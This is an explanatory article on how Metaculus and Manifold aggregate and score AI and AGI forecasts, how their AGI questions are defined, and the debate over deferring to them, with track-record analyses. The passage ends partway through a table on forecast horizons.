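# Metaculus and Manifold on AI Questions: Their Track Records and the Case for Deferring to Them

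## How the two platforms make and score AI forecasts

Metaculus and Manifold are public websites where anyone can forecast future events, and both host many questions about artificial intelligence. People who argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive often quote the sites' probabilities and dates. AGI means roughly an AI system that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about how far to rely on these forecasts. Enough AI questions have now resolved to check the sites' track records, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing how each site produces its forecasts, how analysts score them, and what counts as AGI in the questions.

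### From many forecasts to one number

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Its users state their probabilities directly. On a yes-or-no question, a user moves a slider to, say, 30%. On a question about a number or a date, the user spreads probability over a range of values. The site's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is the median of these forecasts, weighted toward recent ones.

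An example from the site's help pages shows how the median works. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. The next day Cedar forecasts 20%, and the Community Prediction drops to 60%, the middle of the three forecasts. When Bailey later withdraws, it drops to 50%. If Cedar had forecast 1%, the Community Prediction would still have dropped to 60% when Cedar joined, because an outlier's distance from the middle doesn't affect the median.

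For years Metaculus published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to users with good records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1 to correct for biases that crowds tend to share. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, but older studies of the track record report both aggregates. By default, neither aggregate includes forecasts from bots. This exclusion matters more than it used to because AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

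Manifold is a prediction market where users trade in mana, a play currency. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of 30%. A trader who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain 0.20 mana on each share bought at that price. Buying pushes the price up, and it settles where nobody wants to trade further, so the forecast comes from trading rather than from a formula that averages users' opinions.

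Metaculus and Manifold weight forecasters differently. On Metaculus, a casual visitor and a specialist each contribute one forecast to the median, while a confident trader on Manifold can gain more influence by staking more. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who objects that a Metaculus user who knows a probability is far too high can't bet heavily against it. The same piece concedes that using the median keeps out wild answers. A drawback of staking is that a price can depend on very few people. *AGI When?*, Manifold's main AGI market, has drawn about 1,100 traders and 1.1 million mana in trades, while *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold copy of a Metaculus question, has drawn 23 traders and about 12,000 mana.

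Metaculus summarises date forecasts with a median, while Manifold shows an "expected" year, which is a mean. If users put some probability on very late dates, the mean is later than the median, so the two sites can show different years even when their users believe the same thing.

### What a forecaster gains by being right

Successful traders on Manifold gain mana. Metaculus forecasters usually receive a score and a place on a leaderboard. Tournaments also award medals and cash, but a commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes the site's forecasters as "generally unpaid", which is accurate for most questions.

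All Metaculus scores derive from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 if the event happens but loses 2.3 if it does not. For a number or a date, the score is the logarithm of the probability density at the true value.

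Metaculus rescales the log score in two ways. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread over all outcomes, so 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and all participants' scores sum to zero. A tournament divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, so someone with a total of 30 wins nine times as much as someone with a total of 10.

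These scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a Baseline score of +28. Saying 90% instead lowers the expected score to +21, because the extra loss if the event doesn't happen outweighs the extra gain if it does.

### Measuring accuracy

Analysts of the platforms' yes-or-no questions mostly use the Brier score instead. For N questions, with forecast p and outcome o (1 for yes, 0 for no) on each, it is the mean squared gap:

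Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. The Community Prediction scored 0.108 on all Metaculus questions that resolved in 2021, including those not about AI.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 100 questions, and 30 of them resolve yes. The 30 yes questions each contribute (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the 70 no questions each contribute 0.3² = 0.09, so the average is 0.21. This beats the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated because events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. But they don't help distinguish the questions that will resolve yes from those that won't, because every question got the same number.

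What this forecaster knew was the base rate, the share of the set that resolved yes. If b is the base rate, always forecasting b scores b × (1 − b), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier skill score measures improvement on that:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score) / (b × (1 − b))

The forecaster who gives 30% on every question gets 1 − 0.21/0.21 = 0. A positive value means the forecasts carried information beyond the base rate, and a negative value means the base rate alone would have done better. The comparison is fairly demanding because nobody knows a set's exact base rate until its questions have resolved.

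A second forecaster splits the same 100 questions into two halves. They give 50% to each question in the first half, where 25 resolve yes, and 10% to each in the second, where 5 resolve yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.17 and a skill score of 0.19. A third forecaster gives 60% to every question that resolves yes and 40% to every question that resolves no. They are very badly calibrated, since the events they gave 60% always happened and the events they gave 40% never did, but their Brier score is 0.16, the best of the three.

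Calibration and information are separate, so a good result on one is no evidence of a good result on the other. *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap* describes a contest between bots and professional forecasters in which the best bot and the professionals were both well calibrated. The professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to what happened and lower ones to what did not.

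Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred point out in a 2023 analysis for Metaculus that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score depends on the questions. If an event's probability is p, the expected Brier score from forecasting p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. A worse score on AI questions than on elections could therefore reflect worse forecasting or harder questions.

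For numbers and dates the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The analyst first rescales the question's range to run from 0 to 1. Write F(x) for the probability that the forecaster gives to the answer being x or lower, and o for the true answer:

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 when the true answer is x or lower and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the average Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will the answer be x or lower?" across every possible cut-off x. Someone who is certain of 0.4 when the truth is 0.6 scores 0.2, the size of the miss. Someone who spreads probability evenly scores 0.083 if the truth lies in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it lies at an edge. The score also depends on the width of the range, so a three-year miss counts for half as much on a 20-year range as on a 10-year one.

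The CRPS and the log score can also penalize the same mistake very differently. The CRPS can never exceed 1, but the log score has no lower limit in principle, so a narrow distribution in the wrong place can drastically lower an average log score. Metaculus reduces this effect by adding a thin uniform layer to every distribution.

### The moment of scoring

Forecasts change while a question is open, so a score depends on which forecasts are counted. Suppose the crowd forecasts 30% for the first 90 days of a 100-day question, then 95% for the last ten days after news breaks, and the question resolves yes. The crowd's Brier score is 0.0025 at the close, which is nearly perfect, but 0.44 when averaged over the question's life. Scored 30 days before resolution, it is 0.49.

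A score taken when a question closes mostly measures whether forecasters read the news. An average over the question's life, which Metaculus uses for its own scores, weights each forecast by how long it stood, so it mixes long-range foresight with last-minute updating. Scoring at a fixed horizon, such as 30 days before resolution, compares forecasts at the same distance from the outcome, but it leaves out questions that were not open that long.

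The question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve yes at any time, but it can resolve no only in 2030. If scoring stopped at the landing, a forecaster could exploit this by predicting nearly 100% in the early years, when only a yes could end the question, and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore counts the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as a zero in the average. An analyst who chooses which forecasts to score by counting back from the resolution date doesn't avoid this problem, because the outcome affects that date.

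The rule can sharply reduce scores on the most quoted questions when they resolve long before their closing dates. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the Weak AGI question, opened on 18 January 2020 with a closing date of 1 January 2200. If it resolved at the start of 2028, about eight of its 180 years would carry a score and the rest would count as zero. A forecaster who had averaged +100 until then would end up with about +4. Metaculus also has a "spot" score, based on forecasts at a single moment, but for this question that moment was two days after opening. Points are therefore very unlikely to be why people keep forecasting on it.

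### What would count as AGI

Metaculus has two main questions on the date of AGI, each with four tests. The Weak AGI question is number 3479, and the harder AGI question is number 5121.

| | Weak AGI question | AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
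| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust Winograd test (working out what a pronoun refers to) | At least 90% mean accuracy on a broad question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematics or coding | The 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark, counting one answer per problem |
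| Game or physical task | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after limited play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. "Adversarial" means the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine.

Both questions require a single unified system to pass all four tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, who counted three of the four criteria for the weak question as met, with only the Atari game outstanding. But his tally relies on a different model for each test: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd test and GPT-4 for the SAT. Even if Metaculus accepted every result, three models passing one test each would not settle the question.

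The wording of the harder question has changed. An earlier version, which survives in Manifold's copy, required at least 75% accuracy on every task in the knowledge test as well as a 90% average. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* captured in March 2026 requires only the 90% average on that test, which is slightly easier because a system can now pass with a low score in one subject. The question still includes a robotics requirement, so an AI that could do all office work but could not assemble a model car would not count.

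According to Manifold's copy, the harder question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The resolution date would be the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. A Metaculus listing from the second half of 2026 shows both questions still open, with roughly 1,800 forecasters on the weak one and 1,900 on the harder one.

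Manifold markets often use a different definition of AGI. *AGI When?* requires only that an AI pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with no robotics or exams. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its topic from the Metaculus question, but its resolution depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one user refused to bet on those terms.

The platforms also differ in who resolves questions. On Metaculus, only administrators can do so, and they can void a question if its wording proves inadequate, in which case nobody gets a score. On Manifold, the user who created a market normally resolves it. This wasn't possible for a family of markets that included RemNi's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, because RemNi's account no longer existed. A moderator stepped in to choose between two definitions, an "Extreme Turing Test" and a "Drop-In Remote Worker", and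 disclosed a conflict of interest because they had bet heavily on NO in the same markets.

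## The case for deferring to the platforms and the case against

Deferring to Metaculus or Manifold means adopting a platform's forecast as your own or giving it a stated weight in yours. Most of the debate over whether to do this has been on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where forecasters and AI researchers often discuss when AGI will arrive. Some people would trust scored forecasts over anyone's reputation. Others treat the platforms as one source among several, and some reject deference on AGI altogether.

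### Trusting scores over reputations

The case for deferring owes a lot to a quarrel about boasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had mocked Metaculus forecasters for updating their AGI dates in predictable directions. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, replied that Yudkowsky had no record of his own to compare with theirs. The post likens him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and claims credit after every fall in the market. Jotto999 says a real track record needs forecasts that are:

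- registered in advance
- clear enough that people agree afterwards on whether the event happened
- expressed as numbers, so that others can check their calibration
- numerous enough to rule out luck and cherry-picking

Metaculus meets this standard far better than most people who talk about AGI. Jotto999 admits that even the site's AGI question once had ambiguities that could have prevented it from resolving, but says people who give dates in conversation usually define their terms much less carefully.

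Jotto999 calls experts' forecasting edge "generally pretty underwhelming" and sees no reason to exempt AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, provides some evidence for this view. It cites a 2015 analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts. But most historical predictions of this kind were informal and vague, so the result is weak evidence of how experts would do under Metaculus's rules.

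One objection is that success on short-range questions proves nothing about a date decades away. Jotto999 answers by imagining two groups of forecasters, one well calibrated on three-year AI questions and one not. Both might do no better than chance on 30-year questions. But if anyone has skill at that range, they are more likely to be in the calibrated group, and the poorly calibrated group could easily do worse than chance. This is a good reason to prefer a forecaster with a good record on AI questions specifically to one without, but it doesn't show that either is reliable at 30 years.

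Jotto999's post is about who may claim to forecast well, and it doesn't tell readers to adopt Metaculus's dates. A later comment on it goes further, arguing that people should stop accepting claims because of expertise or argument alone when forecasts implicitly contradict them.

### Using the platforms as one input

In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) called the new dates concerning, and commenters discussed whether anyone should believe them. Gabriel Mukobi described such forecasts as rough averages of what informed people think. He advised readers to form their own view first, then compare it with the platform's, and to watch how the crowd's view changes over time.

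Vasco Grilo was unsure how far to trust Metaculus, but didn't think it was obvious that people should ignore its AI forecasts. He looked up the site's scores on past AI questions at several times before they resolved, and found that one of its two aggregates had done much better than the other. Using scores on AI questions is a sensible way to decide how much to defer, because a record on elections or epidemics may not carry over to AI.

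Grilo also pointed to a review of AGI forecasts by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch asked its staff how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem, then averaged the answers and scaled the averages to sum to one. Besides Metaculus, the review covered Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with strong records), a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, and the personal forecasts of the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky.

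| Forecast | Weight | Median date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 2040 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2060 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 2059 | 40% |

The 0.23 is Metaculus's share of the trust that Epoch's staff divided among five sources, not a 23% chance that Metaculus is right. An equal split would have given each source 0.20. Epoch noted that Metaculus had performed strongly in general but that its accuracy on long-term AI questions was unclear.

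The weight given to Metaculus also made little difference to the result. Epoch took a weighted average of the forecasts' log odds, which gives a 57% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050. Without Metaculus, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the figure would be about 55%. The sources weren't fully independent either, since Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus.

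How much someone should defer may also depend on how well they know the subject. One person who replied to Jotto999 trusted their own AGI forecasts more than Metaculus's, but expected to do worse than the site on most other subjects and admitted to having little track record. They thought it reasonable for people who don't know the AI literature to defer to Metaculus rather than to the commenter or to Yudkowsky. These positions are consistent, because a specialist can have good reasons to disagree with the crowd even though outsiders have no easy way to tell which of several confident specialists to believe.

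A post from March 2026 argues that "defer to the experts" is empty advice unless it specifies which experts. Metaculus's crowd, Yudkowsky and a typical professor of machine learning would give very different answers. Choosing superforecasters (generalists with excellent records) favors calibration, while choosing the heads of AI companies favors inside information. The post still supports deferring, as long as people learn enough about AI to choose their sources well.

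The same author warns that crowd forecasts depend on forecasters' independence. Deferring to the crowd can be sensible for each forecaster and still make the aggregate less informative. If 70 of 100 forecasters copy a median of 2035 while the other 30 study new evidence and move to 2030, the median stays at 2035. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, but that helps only if the 70 copied forecasts are older than the 30 new ones.

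### Reasons not to defer on AGI

In the discussion of Leong's post, Guy Raveh objected most strongly, saying that Metaculus's AGI forecasts were no more reliable than chance and that people shouldn't defer to them. Mukobi asked what "chance" meant, since an even spread over all future years would obviously do worse than Metaculus. Raveh replied that the forecasts gave no more information than a coin flip about whether AGI would come in one period or another, and that there was no default distribution to compare them with. This makes the claim hard to test on the date of AGI itself, but on yes-or-no questions forecasts can be compared with a coin flip's known score.

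A commenter on the career-advice thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* similarly objected that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no base rate. The commenter also thought Metaculus's answers were inconsistent, because they put 11 years between weak and general AI but only about ten months between general AI and superintelligence. The 11-year gap isn't a contradiction in itself, since only the question about general AI requires robotics.

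Others accept that Metaculus has a good general record but deny that this settles the AGI question. One reply in the debate over Jotto999's post argued that it isn't strange to think Metaculus is wrong on one unusually hard question, whatever its results on loosely related ones. A physicist, for example, could reasonably doubt a single forecast about physics without first outscoring the site on technology in general. This is correct, because a site with a good average can still be badly wrong on individual questions. But the argument gives an outsider no reason to believe the physicist, and the person making it said they weren't asking anyone to defer to Yudkowsky instead.

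Cotra offers a more concrete alternative. Around the end of 2024 she wrote that on AI timelines she now deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that work closely with frontier AI systems. She thought they understood the conceptual arguments as well as she did and had much more practical experience. She had helped fund tests made up of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI agents to master these tests within two or three years, but the agents were on course to do so in about half that time.

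Cotra's choice still relied partly on track records. She trusted employees of AI companies less, despite their even greater practical experience, because some had wrongly predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. She and Jotto999 both count past predictions as evidence, but they disagree about how much hands-on knowledge can make up for the lack of a formal score.

A separate problem is that even a perfect forecast on the AGI questions may not tell readers what they want to know, because of how the questions are worded. When a commenter on Leong's post wondered why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4, Erich Grunewald replied that the question was really about its specific resolution criteria. David Mathers added that none of the criteria requires anything transformative, such as automating all labor or scientific research. The tests matter only if passing them coincides with the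 changes people care about.

The definition a question uses can change the forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. They argue that platforms need verifiable criteria, which narrows the question and probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in expert surveys. Narrow criteria can also delay a date. One forecaster on the weak question had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to build a single system that handled both language and video games. If no one did, AI could have the relevant abilities for years before the question resolved.

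### Rewards that arrive years later

Forecasters on both platforms receive most of their reward when a question resolves, which may take decades for questions about AGI. The long wait gives them little reason to do careful research, and it can distort what they report, even under scoring rules that normally reward honesty.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied questions that, like the one about a Moon landing, can resolve early only as a yes. Many AI questions have this form. A forecaster who prefers early rewards will care more about their score if the event happens soon, so they have a reason to exaggerate its probability. If p is their true probability for the event, e is the probability that it happens early, and r is the extra value they place on an early reward, their best report is:

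Reported probability = (p + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

Suppose the true probability is 30%, including a 20% chance that the event happens early, and the forecaster values an early reward twice as much as a late one, so that r is 1. Their best report is 0.5/1.2, or about 42%. The same incentive makes forecasts of dates too early. Someone who thinks an event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years should give a median of ten years. If they discount future rewards by 5% a year, their best report under the CRPS is a median of about 7.6 years.

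To see whether people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann compared Metaculus questions that had fixed resolution dates with questions that could resolve yes early. They compared each of 202 active forecasters' predictions across the two types, adjusting for differences in topic. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on questions that could resolve early. For events that happened 70% of the time, forecasts on questions that could resolve early averaged 79%.

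The difference is convincing, but the explanation is less certain. By the formula above, if two-thirds of the yes outcomes come early, forecasters would need to value an early reward about a quarter more than a late one. That seems like a lot of impatience when half the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead. People may instead overestimate how quickly things change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the error reverses when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, as their theory predicts, though they found only a limited number of these questions. They expect the effect to be stronger over longer periods, but most of the long-term questions have yet to resolve.

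A different problem with prediction markets is that traders have less reason to bet on questions that take years to resolve. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a share that costs $0.50 and has a 60% chance of paying $1. The expected profit is $0.10 whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the trader could earn more from a bond. Manifold traders can't buy bonds with mana, but they can use it in markets that resolve sooner. One former user gave up on the site after a large bet locked up all their mana for a year.

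Locked-up funds tend to push prices towards 50%. If "yes" costs 0.20, a bet on "no" costs 0.80, so people who think the price is too high must tie up four times as much per share as those who think it is too low. At a price of 0.80 the reverse is true. Maresca cites a study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction market, that found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points on distant events. In Maresca's own simulation, which used language models as traders, extending the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of error. The simulation held the traders' information constant, which is hard to do in a study of real markets, but language models may trade more rationally than people. The effect on Manifold could therefore be small or fairly large. It would make AGI look too likely by an early, improbable date and too unlikely by a later, probable one.

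### From short questions to AGI

Even with better incentives, forecasters' skill on short-term questions might not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it does, since someone can be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given test next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence. They also cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of discussion. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* likewise finds limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to long-range questions.

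These doubts weaken the case for adopting a platform's date outright, but they also apply to the alternatives. AI researchers have no track record of predicting AGI either, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how to weight forecasting skill against technical knowledge. They recommend using forecasts to plan for a range of scenarios, which is close to treating the platforms as one input.

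Resolved questions can't show who is right about the date of AGI, but they can test two of the disagreements. One is whether the platforms' AI forecasts carry any information. If Raveh's doubt applies to AI questions in general, the forecasts should do no better than a coin flip. Beating a coin flip would be evidence against that doubt, and beating the base rate as well would be stronger evidence.

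It also matters whether the forecasts consistently err in one direction. Hoga and Lehmann's theory implies that forecasters expect AI milestones too soon, while Yudkowsky's criticism implies that they expect them too late. Anyone who defers to the platforms could correct for a consistent error by moving the dates, but could do little about errors in both directions.

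## Do the platforms' AI forecasts beat chance?

Forecasts on both platforms have usually beaten a coin flip on resolved AI questions. Whether they also beat the base rate depends on the platform, which of Metaculus's two aggregates is scored, and how far ahead people were forecasting. The Community Prediction, the Metaculus figure people usually quote, has the weakest results.

### A score close to a coin flip

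In March 2023, Guy Raveh called Metaculus's AGI forecasts no more reliable than chance. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023), published the same day, gave figures that partly supported him. In Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237, against 0.126 on all questions. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The Metaculus Prediction did much better on the AI category, scoring 0.168, although the two aggregates were almost level on all questions.

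About 36.5% of the category's yes-or-no questions had resolved yes, so a forecaster who said 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232. Grilo didn't calculate skill scores, but they follow from his figures:

- Community Prediction: 1 − 0.237/0.232 ≈ −0.02
- Metaculus Prediction: 1 − 0.168/0.232 ≈ 0.28

The Community Prediction was therefore about as accurate as the base rate, while the Metaculus Prediction's error was more than a quarter lower than the base rate's. The minus sign in the first result means little, because when Grilo recalculated the Community Prediction's score from forecasts sampled at regular intervals, he got 0.230, which gives a skill of +0.01.

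Nobody could have known the 36.5% in advance, so *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) also tests a rule that forecasters could have used at the time. The rule's forecast for each question is (yes + 1)/(resolved + 2), where the counts come from earlier questions in the same categories. Across several AI categories, the rule scored 0.248, barely better than always saying 50%. The Community Prediction scored 0.210 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.160. The Community Prediction did worse than the rule in two of the categories, but each had only seven questions.

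A score of 0.210 is only slightly better than guessing 50% on every question. As Grilo points out, a forecaster would get that score by saying 54% for everything that happened and 46% for everything that didn't. He thought that replacing 50% with numbers like these would rarely change a decision, though the gain would be larger on some questions. Metaculus retired the better aggregate in 2024.

### Metaculus's reply

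In May 2023 Metaculus published a response by three of its staff, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred. They objected that the 0.237 covered only a small subset of the site's AI questions, a limit Grilo had also mentioned. They pooled four AI categories, which gave them 64 yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts, and 88 questions about numbers or dates with 13,683 forecasts. They averaged each question's score over the time it was open.

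| | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 number and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.172 (uniform distribution) |

The 0.207 is close to the 0.210 Grilo reported for the AI categories, but the 0.182 is worse than his 0.160. The staff didn't explain the difference. Grilo also reported 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction a tenth of the way through each question's life, but the match may be a coincidence.

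They mainly argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse on questions whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. To see how much luck might matter, they repeatedly simulated the outcomes of the 64 questions, treating the average Community Prediction on each as its true probability. Nearly a quarter of the simulations gave a score worse than 0.207. They concluded that nobody could call the forecasts "near chance", because the data couldn't rule out perfect calibration.

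Good calibration isn't evidence that a forecaster has information about individual questions, because someone who gave the base rate on all 64 questions would easily pass a calibration test.

The simulation was also too lenient. An average over a question's life includes forecasts made after most of the news is out, so it isn't a fair estimate of the probability beforehand. Suppose a crowd says 50% until a coin lands, then says 100% or 0% for just as long. Its forecasts are calibrated at every moment and score 0.125. But its average forecast for the side that came up is 75%, so the simulation would reverse a quarter of the results and give an expected score of about 0.19 or worse. A crowd with real calibration problems could therefore pass.

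A better test would check whether forecasts were higher on the questions that resolved yes. An analyst could shuffle the 64 forecasts among the questions many times and count how often the shuffled forecasts scored as well as the originals. If they almost never did, the originals must have contained some information about individual questions.

Comparing 0.207 with 0.25 is also inconclusive, because always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline when most questions resolve no. If 36.5% of the 64 questions resolved yes, as in Grilo's narrower category, the Community Prediction's skill relative to always forecasting the base rate was about 0.11 and the Metaculus Prediction's about 0.22. If only 29% resolved yes, the Community Prediction's skill was zero. The Metaculus analysis doesn't give the base rate, so its yes-or-no results show an improvement on a coin flip but not whether the forecasts beat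 the base rate.

The evidence from the number and date questions is stronger. The Community Prediction's CRPS was 44% lower than that of a uniform guess, and when the staff resampled the questions, it did as badly as the uniform guess in fewer than one sample in 1,000. As the staff concluded, luck is a poor explanation for this. But a uniform guess can be a weak baseline. It scores 0.172 if every answer lies about a fifth of the way along the question's range, and almost the same if the answers are spread evenly. If the answers did cluster like that, a forecaster who had noticed the pattern would do far better than a uniform guess without knowing anything about AI.

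On these questions, the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the Community Prediction. A staff member explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst misses, and that pushing the forecasts further towards the extremes made them worse. This adjustment may have helped on yes-or-no questions, but it could therefore make forecasts worse on questions about dates, which include the main AGI questions.

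The staff also warned that a good record across their AI categories doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any one question. Those categories included questions about funding, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI systems can do. The staff didn't claim that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated.

One reader asked for the data and analysis so that others could reproduce the work, noting "an obvious conflict of interest" but not alleging any mistakes. The analyst replied that the data were available through Metaculus's public data interface. The code was part of a larger, messy project, but the analyst offered to send it privately or tidy it up for publication. Grilo's similar score of 0.210 is only a partial check, because he took it from Metaculus's own track-record page.

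All of these scores date from spring 2023, and many AI questions have resolved since. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a Community Prediction score of 0.084 on 568 questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025, but those questions cover all topics. Its topic comparison includes only 24 technology questions, too few to update the record on AI.

### AI markets on Manifold

The evidence from Manifold covers many more questions. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, analyzes Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets, which the author had the AI model Claude Opus 5 collect. The author dropped about a third of the markets because they lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. The skill scores below compare prices at three moments with the base rate for each topic.

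| Topic | Markets | Base rate | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.318 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.368 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.336 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.244 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.356 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
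| Mathematics | 400 | 0.347 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |

AI markets were already more informative than their base rate three days after opening. This is better evidence against the coin-flip view than anything from Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, because the comparison uses a harder baseline and thousands of markets. But one model release can settle many markets at once, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of markets. The score of 0.637 just before resolution is less impressive, because by then traders have often seen most of the relevant news.

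Metaculus's staff suspected that AI questions are harder than most. Manifold shows little sign of this, since AI was near the middle of its 100 largest topics for early skill.

Across all topics, Manifold prices a few days after opening were about eight percentage points too high on average, and the gap shrank to one point near resolution. Some of the early gap probably came from 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved yes. Markets with very little trading did barely better than the base rate. Accuracy improved with trading up to about 10,000 mana and then levelled off or got worse, so the huge trading volume on Manifold's main AGI market does not guarantee a better forecast.

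The early skill of 0.165 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.18, which is 16.5% below the 0.318 × 0.682 ≈ 0.217 that the base rate alone would score. This doesn't show that Manifold is better than the Community Prediction (0.207) or equal to the Metaculus Prediction (0.182), because the questions and base rates differ, and the Manifold figure uses prices from one early moment while the Metaculus figures average over each question's life. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. That forecaster would have no skill but a Brier score of about 0.01, far better than any of these.

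Choosing different questions can change a score even when the forecasts stay the same. Spiro dropped 154 questions that three language models had all answered correctly with extreme confidence, because the models had probably seen the answers in training. This changed the Community Prediction's score from 0.084 to 0.100. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* still compares raw scores across the platforms, 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold, though it notes that the questions aren't all the same. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* uses a fairer method, comparing forecasts over the same period on questions that a bot had copied from one site to the other.

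Skill scores make comparisons easier, but a good average could still hide poor forecasts of unlikely events, such as AGI arriving within a year. This is because Brier scores depend heavily on questions that could easily go either way. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who improves only modestly on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better overall score of about 0.10.

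### Forecasts made further ahead

Most AGI forecasts look years ahead, and few AI questions allow a test at that distance. When a reader asked how accuracy changed with time, Grilo looked up these scores for Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
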